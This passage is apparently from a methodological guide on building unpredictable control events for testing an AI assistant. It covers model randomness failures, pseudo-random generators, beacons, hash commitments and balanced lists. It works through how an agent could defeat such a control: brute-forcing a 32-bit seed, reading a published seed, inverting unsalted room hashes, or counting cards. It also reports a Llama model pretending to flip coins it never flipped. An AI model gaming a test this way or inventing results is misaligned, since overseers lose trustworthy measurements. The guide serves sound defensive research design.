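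But the even split arose because the experiment listed the options in both orders equally often, and all six models nearly always chose whichever came first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. An opponent who could see the order of the options would have predicted almost every choice correctly.

When the prize for matching on one option was four times as large, the models in that role chose that option in 95 to 99.7% of replies. In an older experiment, people chose it 96% of the time. In equilibrium, this player should still choose each option half the time, because an opponent who expects them to pick the larger prize will avoid that option.

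The study also gave models the odds and asked them only to make choices that matched. No model did this reliably without a tool, even when shown its own earlier choices. With a tool that returned random numbers, the models came close to the requested odds. Most could still be exploited in the game with the tool, because there they had to choose the odds themselves.

### Choices computed from an identifier

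Ezaki and colleagues found a subtler version of this in reasoning models. They told each model that it was one agent in a group, that each agent would either participate or not, and that the agents couldn't communicate. The group's loss was $(f-q)^2$, where $f$ was the share of agents that participated and $q$ was a target, usually one third. The prompt also contained an irrelevant subject line and a random 32-character hexadecimal identifier for the agent.

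The prompt didn't ask for a random choice. But the group will do reasonably well if every agent participates with probability one third, and the agents can use the identifier to do this.

GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a very large number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of the range. GPT-5.4 mini tended to participate when the number was divisible by three, and other models mixed the two rules or followed one only at certain targets. In all seven model settings with reasoning, choices depended on the identifier. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 followed neither rule when reasoning was off, so reasoning seems to have created the pattern in these models.

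With random identifiers, the models that used the threshold would participate 29 to 33% of the time, close to a one-third chance. But when they saw the same identifier twice, they gave the same answer 78 to 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for independent draws.

The researchers then formed 64 groups of four agents for each condition. When every agent had its own identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol and groups of Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent draws would have. When all four agents in a group saw the same identifier, the average participation rate stayed the same, but the agents nearly always acted together:

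| What the four agents saw | GPT-6 Sol: unanimous groups | Expected if independent | Gemini 3.8 Flash: unanimous groups | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared identifier | 91% | 19% | 88% | 22% |
| The same, with an instruction to choose at random and independently | 61% | 18% | 69% | 40% |
| No identifier | 39% | 33% | never participated | – |

The last row shows that identical prompts alone don't explain the result for GPT-6 Sol. Without an identifier, its groups were unanimous only slightly more often than groups of independent agents would have been. The explicit instruction to randomise reduced the problem but left most groups unanimous. With that instruction and no identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated only 3% of the time and Gemini never did, although the instruction stated a probability of one third.

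A common type of identifier that begins with its creation time caused another failure. The leading digits are currently in the lowest 1% of the range, so all such identifiers fall in the lowest third. GPT-6 Sol agents that saw them participated 95% of the time, and Gemini agents 93%. In a follow-up with much smaller targets, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed with the identifier's date, as the threshold rule predicts.

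The rules didn't always hold. The effect was weaker when the label made the identifier seem to belong to a record instead of the agent, though 59% of GPT-6 Sol's groups were still unanimous. When the identifiers were just the numbers 1 to 4, the researchers' predictions failed altogether. GPT-6 Luna depended less on the identifier, and only a third of its groups were unanimous. The threshold rule was also weaker at a target of one half, the case most like a coin flip. The researchers fixed 89 predictions in advance across their studies, and 21 failed.

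In a separate task that did ask for random selection, the models' choices were again either predictable from identifiers or too rare.

### Why this is the hardest case for a control

If an outcome maker always picks room 3, the pattern is obvious within a few days. If it computes the room from a random identifier, its outcomes can have perfect frequencies, no repetition avoidance and no pattern from one day to the next, because the identifiers have these properties. No test of the list of rooms would detect the rule, but a forecaster that sees the same identifier could still predict the room.

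Suppose every visit has a booking number, and the first of its 16 possible characters decides the room: the lowest four send the visitor to room 1, the next four to room 2, and so on. If the outcome maker and the assistant each follow this rule 80% of the time and otherwise pick uniformly, the expected hit rate is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac34\times0.8^2=73\%.$$

As in the frost example, correcting for frequencies or shuffling the days leaves the baseline at 25%. But here, no two days have the same booking number, so shuffling only among similar days doesn't help either unless the researcher guesses which part of the number matters.

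This example goes beyond the findings, since Ezaki and colleagues studied choices between two options. But it doesn't require both sides to run on the same model. When GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models were given the same identifiers, their choices matched 91 to 95% of the time, compared with 53% expected from independent draws. The researchers had selected those identifiers to tell the two rules apart, so the figure for ordinary identifiers may differ.

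The same study also contains the best evidence for a remedy, which is to give models a random number instead of relying on them to make one up, which they do badly. In one condition, each agent's prompt included a private random number between 0 and 1 in place of the identifier. In all 768 answers, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash participated if and only if that number was below one third. The models also followed supplied draws almost without exception in the other task.

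### Getting fair flips from a biased coin

In 1951, the mathematician John von Neumann also described a way to get fair outcomes from a biased source, such as an unfair coin, without measuring the bias. You flip the coin twice and count heads then tails as heads, and tails then heads as tails. If both flips are the same, you discard them and start again.

Suppose the ten flips HH, TH, HT, TT, HT come up, where H is heads and T is tails. The first and fourth pairs go in the bin, and the others give tails, heads, heads. If the coin lands on heads with a probability $p$, the two useful pairs have the probabilities

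$$p(1-p)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)p,$$

which are always equal. For a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time, each has a probability of 24%. About half the pairs are wasted, so each fair result takes 4.2 flips on average.

You can get fair results from a biased coin by flipping it twice, keeping the first flip if the two differ and starting again if they match. In principle this would work on GPT-4o, which answered heads in 85% of separate requests for a coin flip. Each fair result would take about eight requests on average. The requests would have to be identical and independent, and the model's probability of answering heads would have to stay the same throughout. Stored answers or a change of model version could break those conditions without the researcher knowing. The method would never produce a result with a model that always answers tails.

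The method fails when flips depend on one another, which is how people and models usually go wrong over a series. The extreme case is a picker who strictly alternates:

HT, HT, HT, HT.

If a sequence of coin flips alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, half the flips are heads, but von Neumann's method outputs heads every time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that GPT-4 often alternated like this at a temperature of zero.

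Milder dependence between flips does less damage, but it still does some. If a coin switches sides on 60% of flips, the method gives heads and tails equally often, but its results repeat about 56% of the time. This happens because a result of heads comes from a pair that ends in tails, so the next flip is probably heads, which makes another heads-then-tails pair more likely. A forecaster who knows this can still beat chance.

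### What a model can safely do

A language model can still help with a control event, as long as something else picks the outcome. The model can describe the possibilities, and a program could then draw from that description. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the requested odds or to list examples that matched them, its average distance from the target was only 0.03. After the draw, the model can also act out the outcome, for example by writing the message of a visitor who is going to room 2.

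Letting a model call a random-number tool can work too. Yang and Zhang report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the requested odds when told to generate their answers with code. But the researcher has to check that the call took place, because a model can make up a random result instead. Xiao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to produce a 1 with a probability of 75% and told it that it had no random-number generator. In one published log, it proposed flipping three coins and answering 0 only if all three came up heads, which would make the answer 1 in 87.5% of cases. Without flipping any coins, it then assumed that they had come up tails, heads, tails, and answered 1.

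The tool's own log should therefore show only one call per outcome, the number it returned and an outcome that matches that number. If a model biased toward room 3 kept drawing until that room came up, up to the four-draw limit set in *Do Language Models Mix?*, it would get room 3 in 68% of cases, even though every number in the log would be random.

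## What kind of randomness is strong enough?

If a tool supplies the random number, the control event is only as unpredictable as the tool. Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random but follows from fixed arithmetic.

### A seed, a state and a rule

A pseudo-random generator starts from a number called the seed. It keeps some numbers in memory, called its state, and applies a fixed rule to turn each state into the next. At every step it outputs the state or something computed from it. Anyone who has the seed and the rule can reproduce the entire output.

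The linear congruential generator, which dates from around 1960, has one of the simplest rules:

$$x_{j+1}=(a\,x_j+c)\bmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after dividing by $m$. Take $a=5$, $c=3$, $m=16$ and a seed of 7. Then $5\times7+3=38$, which leaves a remainder of 6. Next, $5\times6+3=33$ leaves 1. The generator runs through all 16 numbers from 0 to 15 before it returns to 7.

There are at least two ways to convert these numbers to room numbers. One is to divide each number by four and add 1 to the remainder. Another is to split the range into quarters, so that 0 to 3 means room 1, 4 to 7 means room 2, and so on.

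| Generator's number | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room by remainder | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Room by quarter | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The remainders follow a simple rotation, and not just because the numbers are small. When $m$ is a power of two, the last $s$ binary digits of the output repeat at least every $2^s$ steps (Matsumoto, Saito and colleagues, *Pseudorandom Number Generation*, 2006). An example generator in a 1980s standards document for the C programming language had $m=2^{31}$, and its output alternated between odd and even numbers. If a researcher had used this generator to assign visitors to two rooms, odd for one and even for the other, the visitors would have alternated between the rooms.

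The rooms by quarter look better, but an assistant that knows the rule can work out the state, and therefore every later room, from the first three days, because each of the 16 possible states leads to a different run of three rooms.

Keeping the constants $a$ and $c$ secret doesn't help much if the observer sees the numbers themselves. Suppose the observer knows that $m=16$ and sees 11, 10, 5. Then, ignoring multiples of 16,

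$$10=11a+c,\qquad 5=10a+c.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $-5=-a$, so $a=5$. Putting that into the first equation gives $c=10-55=-45$, which is 3 after adding 48. The next number must be $5\times5+3=28$, or 12 after subtracting 16, as in the table.

### Passing tests while remaining predictable

The Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura developed in 1997, is a much better generator and the default in Python, R and many other programs. Its output repeats only after $2^{19937}-1$ steps. Matsumoto and colleagues report that it passes stringent tests of randomness with more than a billion samples.

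The Mersenne Twister's state consists of 624 numbers of 32 binary digits (bits) each. To make a new number, the program combines bits from three of the old ones, then scrambles the result slightly and outputs it. The scrambling is reversible, so each output reveals one number of the state. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) notes that 624 consecutive outputs are enough to rebuild all 19,968 bits, after which an observer can compute every later output.

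Matsumoto warns on the *Mersenne Twister Home Page* that the generator is meant for simulations and is not cryptographically secure as it stands. A simulation of traffic or nuclear physics needs numbers with the right statistical properties, but no observer is trying to predict the next one.

Adding more statistical tests can't guarantee that a sequence is unpredictable, because the sequence may have a pattern that none of them checks. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) gives an example with strings of eight bits. Every bit is 1 half the time, and every pair of bits takes its four possible values equally often. But the second, third and sixth bits always add up to an even number, so anyone who has seen the second and third knows the sixth.

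### The next-bit test

Cryptographers define a secure generator by how hard it is to predict. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, of an MIT cryptography course, states the condition, the next-bit test, roughly as follows. Choose a secret seed of $\lambda$ bits at random and let the generator produce the bits $b_1,b_2,\dots$ from it. For every feasible algorithm $A$ and every position $i$,

$$\Pr\big[A(b_1,\dots,b_i)=b_{i+1}\big]\le\tfrac12+\mu(\lambda),$$

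where $\mu(\lambda)$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of $\lambda$. "Feasible" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. The algorithm may know the generator's rule, but not its seed.

The computer scientist Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator which passes the next-bit test also passes every other feasible statistical test. Stanford's course notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* give the proof, which turns any test that can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness into a way to predict its next bit.

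Suppose some test accepts $n$ bits from the generator more often than it accepts $n$ fair coin flips, and that the difference in probability is $\varepsilon$. Now replace the coin flips with the generator's bits one at a time, from the left. The $n$ replacements together raise the acceptance rate by $\varepsilon$, so at least one of them must raise it by $\varepsilon/n$ or more. To predict the bit at that position, take the generator's earlier bits, guess the next one at random, fill the remaining places with coin flips and run the test. Keep the guess if the test accepts, and reverse it otherwise. This prediction is right with a probability of at least

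$$\tfrac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

For example, choosing one of four rooms for each of 100 visits takes 200 bits. If a feasible test's pass rate differed by 10 percentage points between these bits and coin flips, a feasible algorithm could predict some bit 50.05% of the time. If no feasible algorithm can do that, no such test exists.

The theorem matters for control events because counting an assistant's hits is a statistical test. Suppose the assistant guesses 100 rooms, and the test accepts the sequence of rooms if more than 33 guesses are right. With a secure generator, a score above 33 must be almost exactly as rare as with a fair die, whatever habits the assistant has. Otherwise the assistant and the count together would be a feasible test that the generator fails. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the assistant avoids repeats, responds to frost or reads booking numbers,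 as long as nothing it sees reveals the seed.

Nobody has proved that a secure generator exists. Kalai's notes state that one exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Matsumoto and colleagues describe a 1986 generator whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes, because anyone who could predict its output could also solve a class of factoring problems. The Ottawa lecture states that no secure generator can exist if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, but this hasn't been proved.

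A control event relies less on this assumption than encryption does. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades, while a room has to stay unpredictable only until the assistant has prepared a room. Control events that are already finished remain sound even if someone later breaks the generator.

The seed needs just as much care. Someone who can try every seed can find the right one, and according to the Ottawa lecture, the effort depends on the length of the seed and hardly at all on the length of the output. Searching all 128-bit seeds at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years, but a seed that is just today's date would be found almost immediately.

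### Physical noise and public beacons

A physical source measures something like the thermal noise in a circuit and turns the measurements into bits, so it has no seed to discover. Matsumoto and colleagues note the drawbacks that it needs hardware, its faults are hard to detect, and nobody can reproduce its output without having recorded it. Raw measurements can also be biased towards one value, so they usually need further processing.

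In practice, computers combine the two approaches. The operating system measures unpredictable physical events on the machine, uses the measurements to seed a secure generator, and supplies that generator's output to other programs. This output is random enough for most control events.

A random draw alone doesn't prove to others that the researcher used the first number drawn. A randomness beacon helps by publicly releasing random numbers on a schedule. If the researcher announces in advance which number will decide the room, others can check the result. The assistant must prepare the room before that number appears, because afterwards it can look the number up too.

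NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a prototype that publishes 512 bits every 60 seconds, enough for 256 choices among four rooms. NIST signs and time-stamps each value and includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so changing an old value would break the chain. The chain doesn't rule out that someone at NIST saw a value before it was published. NIST also warns against using the values as secret keys, since they are public.

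drand avoids relying on one organisation. It is a network of independent operators, and it can produce a number only when enough of them take part. According to the League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*, more than twenty organisations run it.

The University of Colorado's beacon uses quantum physics to certify that its numbers were unpredictable. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe how it works:

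1. The university publishes the settings for its statistical analysis before the experiment starts.
2. NIST creates pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose measurements are linked, and sends the two halves of each pair to stations about 110 metres apart.
3. While the photons are travelling, each station randomly chooses one of two ways to measure its photon. The experiment makes 15 million such trials in about a minute.
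4. The university's computers check whether the results are correlated too strongly for the outcomes to have been settled in advance. They must certify at least 820 bits of unpredictability.
5. A program condenses the results into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits. For this it needs a random seed, which comes from a drand value published after the experimental data are fixed.

During its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. The certificate assumes that no signal travels faster than light, that the stations choose their measurements independently of the devices, that the timing is accurate and that the recording equipment is secure. It doesn't require a detailed model of the photon source or the detectors.

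These assumptions are weaker than those behind most physical sources, but it's hard to think of a meeting-room test that would need assumptions this weak. The useful feature for a researcher is the public record, which drand also provides. Drand publishes values more often than the Colorado beacon, which averaged 186 a day.

### Can a neural network learn the rule?

Some recent experiments have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the output of pseudo-random generators. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, began with linear congruential generators. They trained each network on sequences made with many values of $a$ and $c$, then tested it on sequences made with values it had not seen, so it had to infer the new rule from the numbers in the sequence.

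For a fixed modulus $m$, this worked up to $m=2^{32}$. At that size, a network trained on 1,024 values of $a$ and 1,024 of $c$ reached 100% accuracy after seeing enough of a sequence. When the modulus was also new to the networks, it worked up to $m=2^{16}$. The sequence length they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of $m$.

Tao and colleagues also examined how a small network made its predictions. It had learned to represent the numbers in binary and copy the last digits from earlier numbers, looking back 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two steps. Assigning rooms by remainder produced a rota because of these same short cycles.

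Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied permuted congruential generators. These keep a linear congruential state hidden and output a shortened, scrambled version of it. One is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. In the largest experiment, they trained a network with 52 million parameters on about 5 billion numbers from a generator with a 22-bit state.

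The networks learned these generators too. One network predicted four types of generator with 16-bit states, each with over 90% accuracy after seeing 512 numbers. In a simpler test, the generator revealed only the top bit of its 16-bit state at each step, so its output looked like coin flips. The network reached 95% accuracy after about 256 flips. So reducing a generator's output to heads or tails doesn't make it safe.

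The size of the state was the main obstacle. To reach 90% accuracy, the network had to see about $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ numbers, which is 128 for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state. From 20 bits upwards, training from scratch failed within the available budget, and the researchers had to start from a network trained on a smaller generator. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the same formula held there, a network would need

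$$\tfrac12\sqrt{2^{128}}=2^{63}\approx9\times10^{18}$$

numbers, or nearly 300 years of output at a billion per second.

Conventional code does far better on the full-sized generator. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage that recovers the state of NumPy's generator from 64 outputs. The attack requires the generator's constants and takes up to 20,000 processor-hours, or 20 hours on a thousand processors.

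Later work on the Mersenne Twister supports the same conclusion. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts the Twister's output. Its weights turned out to encode the known algebraic rule, and it was no faster than running that rule directly. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can run either a linear congruential generator or the Twister internally. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

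None of these results shows a weakness in a secure generator. Tao and Barkeshli leave such generators to future work, and the next-bit test covers neural networks because they are algorithms. A network that could predict a properly seeded secure generator with feasible computation would refute the hardness assumption on which the generator's security rests.

### Would an ordinary generator do?

A researcher might reasonably object that all this is excessive. The networks were specially trained on millions of sequences, while the assistant will see at most a hundred rooms. If the researcher uses the Mersenne Twister and keeps the seed secret, no present-day forecaster is likely to beat 25%.

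The mathematical case for the objection is even stronger. A hundred rooms reveal about 200 bits of information about a state of nearly 20,000 bits. Matsumoto and colleagues also note that the Twister is equidistributed in 623 dimensions, which means that every possible run of 623 outputs occurs equally often over its full cycle, apart from a negligible exception for the run of zeros. If the researcher chose the whole starting state at random and used one output per room, the first 623 rooms would be practically as unpredictable as rolls of a die, even to a forecaster with unlimited computing power.

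But researchers rarely choose the whole state at random. The Twister's standard start-up routine fills all 624 numbers from a single 32-bit seed, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. An agent that can run code could try them all. Twenty rooms would almost always be enough to single out the right seed, and at a million seeds per second the search would take about 72 minutes. If the agent guessed at the chance level for 20 days and then knew every room, it would expect

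$$20\times0.25+80=85$$

hits in 100 days. An assistant that heats meeting rooms has little reason to go to such trouble. Still, the researcher wants a control that works whatever the assistant tries, and shouldn't have to assume that it won't try this.

Often the forecaster wouldn't need to search, because researchers commonly fix the seed in their code and publish the code so that others can repeat the experiment. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, warns that anyone who knows or guesses the seed of Python's standard generator can predict the entire sequence. If the code is online before the test, or in the assistant's training data, the assistant can run it to compute the rooms.

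A secret seed that somebody made up is little better, because people and models pick seeds with the same habits they use to pick rooms. GPT-4o picked 42 most often when choosing a number from 1 to 100, and 42 is also a popular seed among programmers. If the seed is between 1 and 100, seeing five of the rooms it generates would usually be enough to work it out.

Fixed seeds can even produce a perfect score by accident. Suppose a researcher checks the scoring program with a dummy forecaster that guesses at random. If the dummy and the outcome maker use separate Python generators, both seeded with 42, and each draws one room a day in the same way, the dummy will be right every time.

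Relying on a default also makes it hard to know which generator is in use. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (*One RNG to Rule Them All*, 2026) examined the major machine-learning frameworks and found that their generators vary with the framework, its software dependencies and the hardware. They warn that these differences and a lack of statistical checks leave openings for attacks.

Python's developers had a similar argument in 2015, after Theo de Raadt, the founder of the OpenBSD operating system, raised concerns about programmers using the Twister for passwords. *PEP 504* (2015) proposed making the operating system's secure generator the default, but its author withdrew it. The developers instead added a separate module, `secrets`, partly because programmers could easily miss or ignore the existing warning.

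A researcher can switch to a secure generator by changing one line of code, replacing `random.randrange(4)` with `secrets.randbelow(4)`. In 2006, Matsumoto and colleagues found secure generators much slower than the Mersenne Twister, which matters for a physics simulation that uses a trillion random numbers. A hundred control days need only 200 bits, which any computer can produce in a fraction of a second.

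A secure generator with a published seed would be as predictable as the Twister, so the researcher should not set a seed and should let the operating system supply fresh randomness. Nobody can then regenerate the rooms by rerunning the code, so the researcher has to save them in a file that the assistant can't open until the test is over.

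## How should a control event be built around the draw?

A single call to a secure generator gives a room that the assistant can't predict. The researcher can still spoil the control, for example by writing the day's message after seeing the number, or by drawing again because the same room came up yesterday. Doing things in the right order prevents most of these mistakes. In the building with four meeting rooms, a control day could run like this:

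1. The researcher lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities, here rooms 1 to 4 at 25% each.
2. The researcher writes everything the assistant will see that day, and saves it.
3. The assistant prepares a room, and a program records which one.
4. The program draws the visitor's room with a secure generator, once.
5. The visitor goes to that room, and the program compares it with the record.
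6. The researcher keeps the draw, whatever happens next.

The researcher writes the messages before the draw because their wording can reveal the room. A researcher who knows that the visitor is going to room 2 may mention the view without noticing. If a later message has to name the room, such as a thank-you note from the visitor, the researcher can write all four versions in advance and use the draw to choose one.

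The same generator should choose the control days. Otherwise the researcher might pick quiet days, and the assistant might behave differently just because those days are quiet.

A day still counts if the visitor cancels after the draw, because a researcher who can see the score will find some cancellations easier to excuse than others. Keeping a complete record of the draws also lets other people look for faults. In 1977 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from three mathematicians about a test of extrasensory perception (ESP) in which people had guessed 722 of 5,000 digits correctly, when chance would give about 500. The mathematicians had asked the experimenter, Charles Tart, for the raw data. Nobody could have checked the digits for a pattern without a list of them.

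### From random bits to rooms

A secure generator produces random bits, usually in bytes, which are groups of eight bits that each represent a number from 0 to 255. To choose among four rooms, the program can divide the byte by four and use the remainder. The four remainders are equally likely because each comes from exactly 64 of the 256 numbers. This method worked badly with the old linear congruential generators, whose last digits repeated in short cycles, but a secure generator doesn't have that fault.

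With ten rooms there is a different problem, because 256 is not a multiple of ten:

| Remainder after dividing by 10 | Bytes that give it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 26 each | 10.16% each |
| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 25 each | 9.77% each |

Programmers call this modulo bias. An assistant that always prepared one of the first six rooms would be right 10.16% of the time instead of 10%. Detecting that difference would take about 230,000 control days by the standard used in the earlier calculations, so the bias is harmless here. It gets much worse when the number of options is close to the number of values. With 200 options and one byte, each of the first 56 options is twice as likely as each of the others.

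The cure is rejection sampling. If the byte is 250 or more, the program throws it away and takes another. That leaves 250 numbers, 25 for each room, at the cost of about 2% of the bytes. In general, Lemire (2018), in *Fast Random Integer Generation in an Interval*, shows that with $L$ bits and $s$ options there are

$$2^L \bmod s$$

surplus values to reject, and that the program needs fewer than two numbers per result on average. Throwing away a byte is safe because the rule exists before the draw and treats every room alike.

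Another common method turns the random number into a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the number of options and rounds down. Lemire warns that this is biased too. Taking a remainder is acceptable if the random number is long enough to make the bias negligible, and NIST requires at least 64 bits more than the options need.

Few researchers will have to write this code themselves. According to *Batched Ranged Random Integer Generation* (2024), the Linux kernel and the standard libraries of Go, Swift and C# have adopted Lemire's version of rejection sampling, and Python's `secrets.randbelow` also rejects surplus values. Anyone who does write it can run all 256 byte values through the program and check that each room comes up 64 times.

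### Proving the order

It is better to make the draw after the assistant has acted, whenever the event allows it, because there is then no outcome to leak. But an outsider has only the researcher's word that the record was made before the draw.

To prove that the record came first, the researcher can publish a hash, or short fingerprint, of it before drawing the room. Each day's entry can include the previous entry's hash, as NIST's beacon values do. *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* traces this idea to a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta, who proposed a timestamping service that links each document's certificate to the one before.

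Sometimes the room has to be settled first, perhaps because the visitor needs directions the evening before. The researcher can then publish a commitment. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* compares this to locking a message in a box and handing over the box. The receiver can't read the message yet, and the sender can no longer change it. With a hash function such as SHA-256, the steps are:

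1. A secure generator draws the room, say 3, and a random value $r$ of 128 bits.
2. The program joins the two and computes the hash $c=H(3,r)$.
3. The researcher publishes $c$ where they can't edit it later.
4. The assistant prepares a room, and the program records it.
5. The researcher publishes the room and $r$. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it equals $c$.

To pass the room off as room 1 afterwards, the researcher would need a different random value that gives the same hash when combined with 1. Finding such a value is infeasible with a good hash function.

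The random value may look like an unnecessary complication, but the commitment is useless without it. There are only four rooms, and the SHA-256 hashes of the single digits never change:

| Room | Its hash begins with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |
| 4 | 4b227777 |

If the researcher publishes a hash that begins with 4e074085, an assistant that can run code needs at most four attempts to find that the visitor is going to room 3. If the hashed text also includes 128 secret random bits, trying every combination is as infeasible as searching for a generator's 128-bit seed.

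The random value must also come from the generator. Brown University's course notes page *Not concealing* points out that even a large set of possible secrets gives little protection if the other side can guess which ones a person is likely to choose, such as friends' birth dates. Each day also needs its own random value, because revealing a shared one after the first day would open all the other commitments.

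A single commitment to a list of 100 rooms also needs a random value. The list is unpredictable at the start, but once the assistant has seen 95 visitors, only 1,024 endings are possible, and it could test them all against the commitment.

### Drawing again

A commitment proves that the researcher didn't change the room after publishing the hash, but not that they accepted the first draw or drew at all.

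Most researchers who redraw probably mean well. The generator returns room 3, where yesterday's visitor also went, and the researcher draws again because the repeat doesn't look random. If they always redraw until the room changes, an assistant that rules out yesterday's room will be right 33% of the time. If they redraw only once and accept the second result, it will still be right 31% of the time. Redrawing brings human repetition avoidance back into the outcomes, even though the generator is as secure as before.

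The same thing happens if the researcher draws the whole list at once and rejects it because of its runs. About 70% of fair 100-day lists contain a run of at least four days in the same room, so rejecting them discards most good lists. In the lists that remain, three days in a row in room 3 mean that the next visitor goes to a different room. This helps a forecaster only slightly, perhaps by half a percentage point, but the researcher gains nothing from it. If the generator seems faulty, the researcher should test it on separate output, fix what is wrong, and then use the first list it produces.

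A researcher who commits to using a future beacon value cannot redraw. For example, the researcher could announce a week ahead that the number NIST's beacon publishes at noon on each control day will decide the room. The assistant has to finish before noon.

The announcement has to be exact. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a NIST draft (Kelsey, Brandão et al., 2019), recommends stating which beacon and time the researcher will use, how a program will turn the beacon's value into a result, and what will happen if the value is missing. The program then hashes this statement together with the value and uses the hash as its random number. Two researchers who use the same noon value therefore get unrelated rooms if their statements differ.

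If nobody publishes a plan in advance, Kelsey and colleagues advise using the value for noon, because a researcher who can choose the minute afterwards can also choose the result. NIST's beacon publishes 1,440 values a day. If the researcher used each value to generate a sequence of five rooms, they would find a minute that produces the particular sequence they wanted on about three days out of four.

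*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, picks ten committee members a year from about 100 volunteers using public numbers named in advance. Share prices and trading volumes turned out to be poor sources, because companies merge, shares split and exchanges suspend trading. Once it is unclear which number counts, it is usually too late to name another source without raising suspicion. Eastlake recommends government lotteries, which run on time and produce clear results. If the draw uses a beacon, a rule set in advance, such as "if the noon value is missing, use the next one published", would settle most of these cases.

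A beacon value is public, so choosing a room that has to stay hidden overnight also requires a secret number. In the afternoon, the researcher's program draws a secret number from 0 to 3, and the researcher publishes a commitment to it. At six o'clock, the beacon supplies a second number from 0 to 3. The two numbers are added, and the room number is the remainder after dividing the sum by four, plus 1. If the secret number is 2 and the beacon's is 3, the sum is 5, the remainder is 1, and the visitor goes to room 2.

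The researcher can't steer this result because they fixed the secret number before the beacon's existed, and the assistant can't work it out because it has only the beacon's number. But if the researcher makes up the secret number, an assistant that tends to pick the same numbers can guess it, add the beacon's number and predict the result more than 25% of the time. If the researcher refuses to open a commitment, that day has to count as a failure of the control, because otherwise they could hide any day they disliked.

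### Balanced lists

Some researchers want each room to come up equally often, which is a more reasonable goal than avoiding runs. *Card Guessing with Partial Feedback* (2020) gives the example of a medical trial with 100 patients and four treatments. The researchers shuffle 100 cards, 25 for each treatment. This guarantees groups of equal size, which a separate random draw for each patient would not.

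The trouble is that a guesser who sees the cards can count them. ESP researchers traditionally used a pack of 25 cards with five copies of each of five symbols. Diaconis (1978), in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, gives the number of correct guesses to expect from someone without any special ability who uses the best strategy:

| What the guesser learns after each card | Expected hits out of 25 |
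|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Whether the guess was right | 6.63 |
| Which card it was | 8.65 |

With full feedback, the best strategy is to name whichever symbol has the most cards left. The best strategy for right-or-wrong feedback is so complicated that finding its expected score took about 15 hours on a large computer of the time. A guesser can still get six hits on average with a much simpler plan, which is to name one symbol until all five copies have turned up and then switch to another.

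An assistant in the building gets at least one of these kinds of feedback if it clears up after visitors, or if a visitor complains about the cold. Diaconis and Graham (1981) derived an approximation for large packs. With $k$ copies of each of $r$ types and full feedback, the expected number of hits is about

$$k+\frac{\pi}{2}M_r\sqrt{k},$$

where $M_r$ is the average of the largest of $r$ draws from a standard bell curve, or 1.029 for four. For 100 days with 25 visits to each room, this gives about 33 hits instead of 25.

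Balancing over short stretches is worse. Suppose that in every block of four days, each room comes up once. An assistant that remembers which rooms are left can expect

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac13+\tfrac12+1=2.08$$

hits per block, or 52 in 100 days. The fourth visitor in each block is completely predictable.

Without feedback, a shuffled balanced list is safe on average, because every guess still has a one-in-four chance of being right. But there's little reason to take the risk, because a control event doesn't need balance the way the medical trial needs groups of similar size to compare its treatments. A control event compares hits with 25%, and fresh draws give that expected hit rate however unevenly the rooms come up.

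Researchers who have already used a balanced list with feedback can rescue some of the data, because they know exactly what the guesser could have worked out. Diaconis calls the method skill scoring. For each guess, it subtracts the probability that the guess was right, given everything the guesser had learned so far:

$$S=\sum_i (Z_i-p_i),$$

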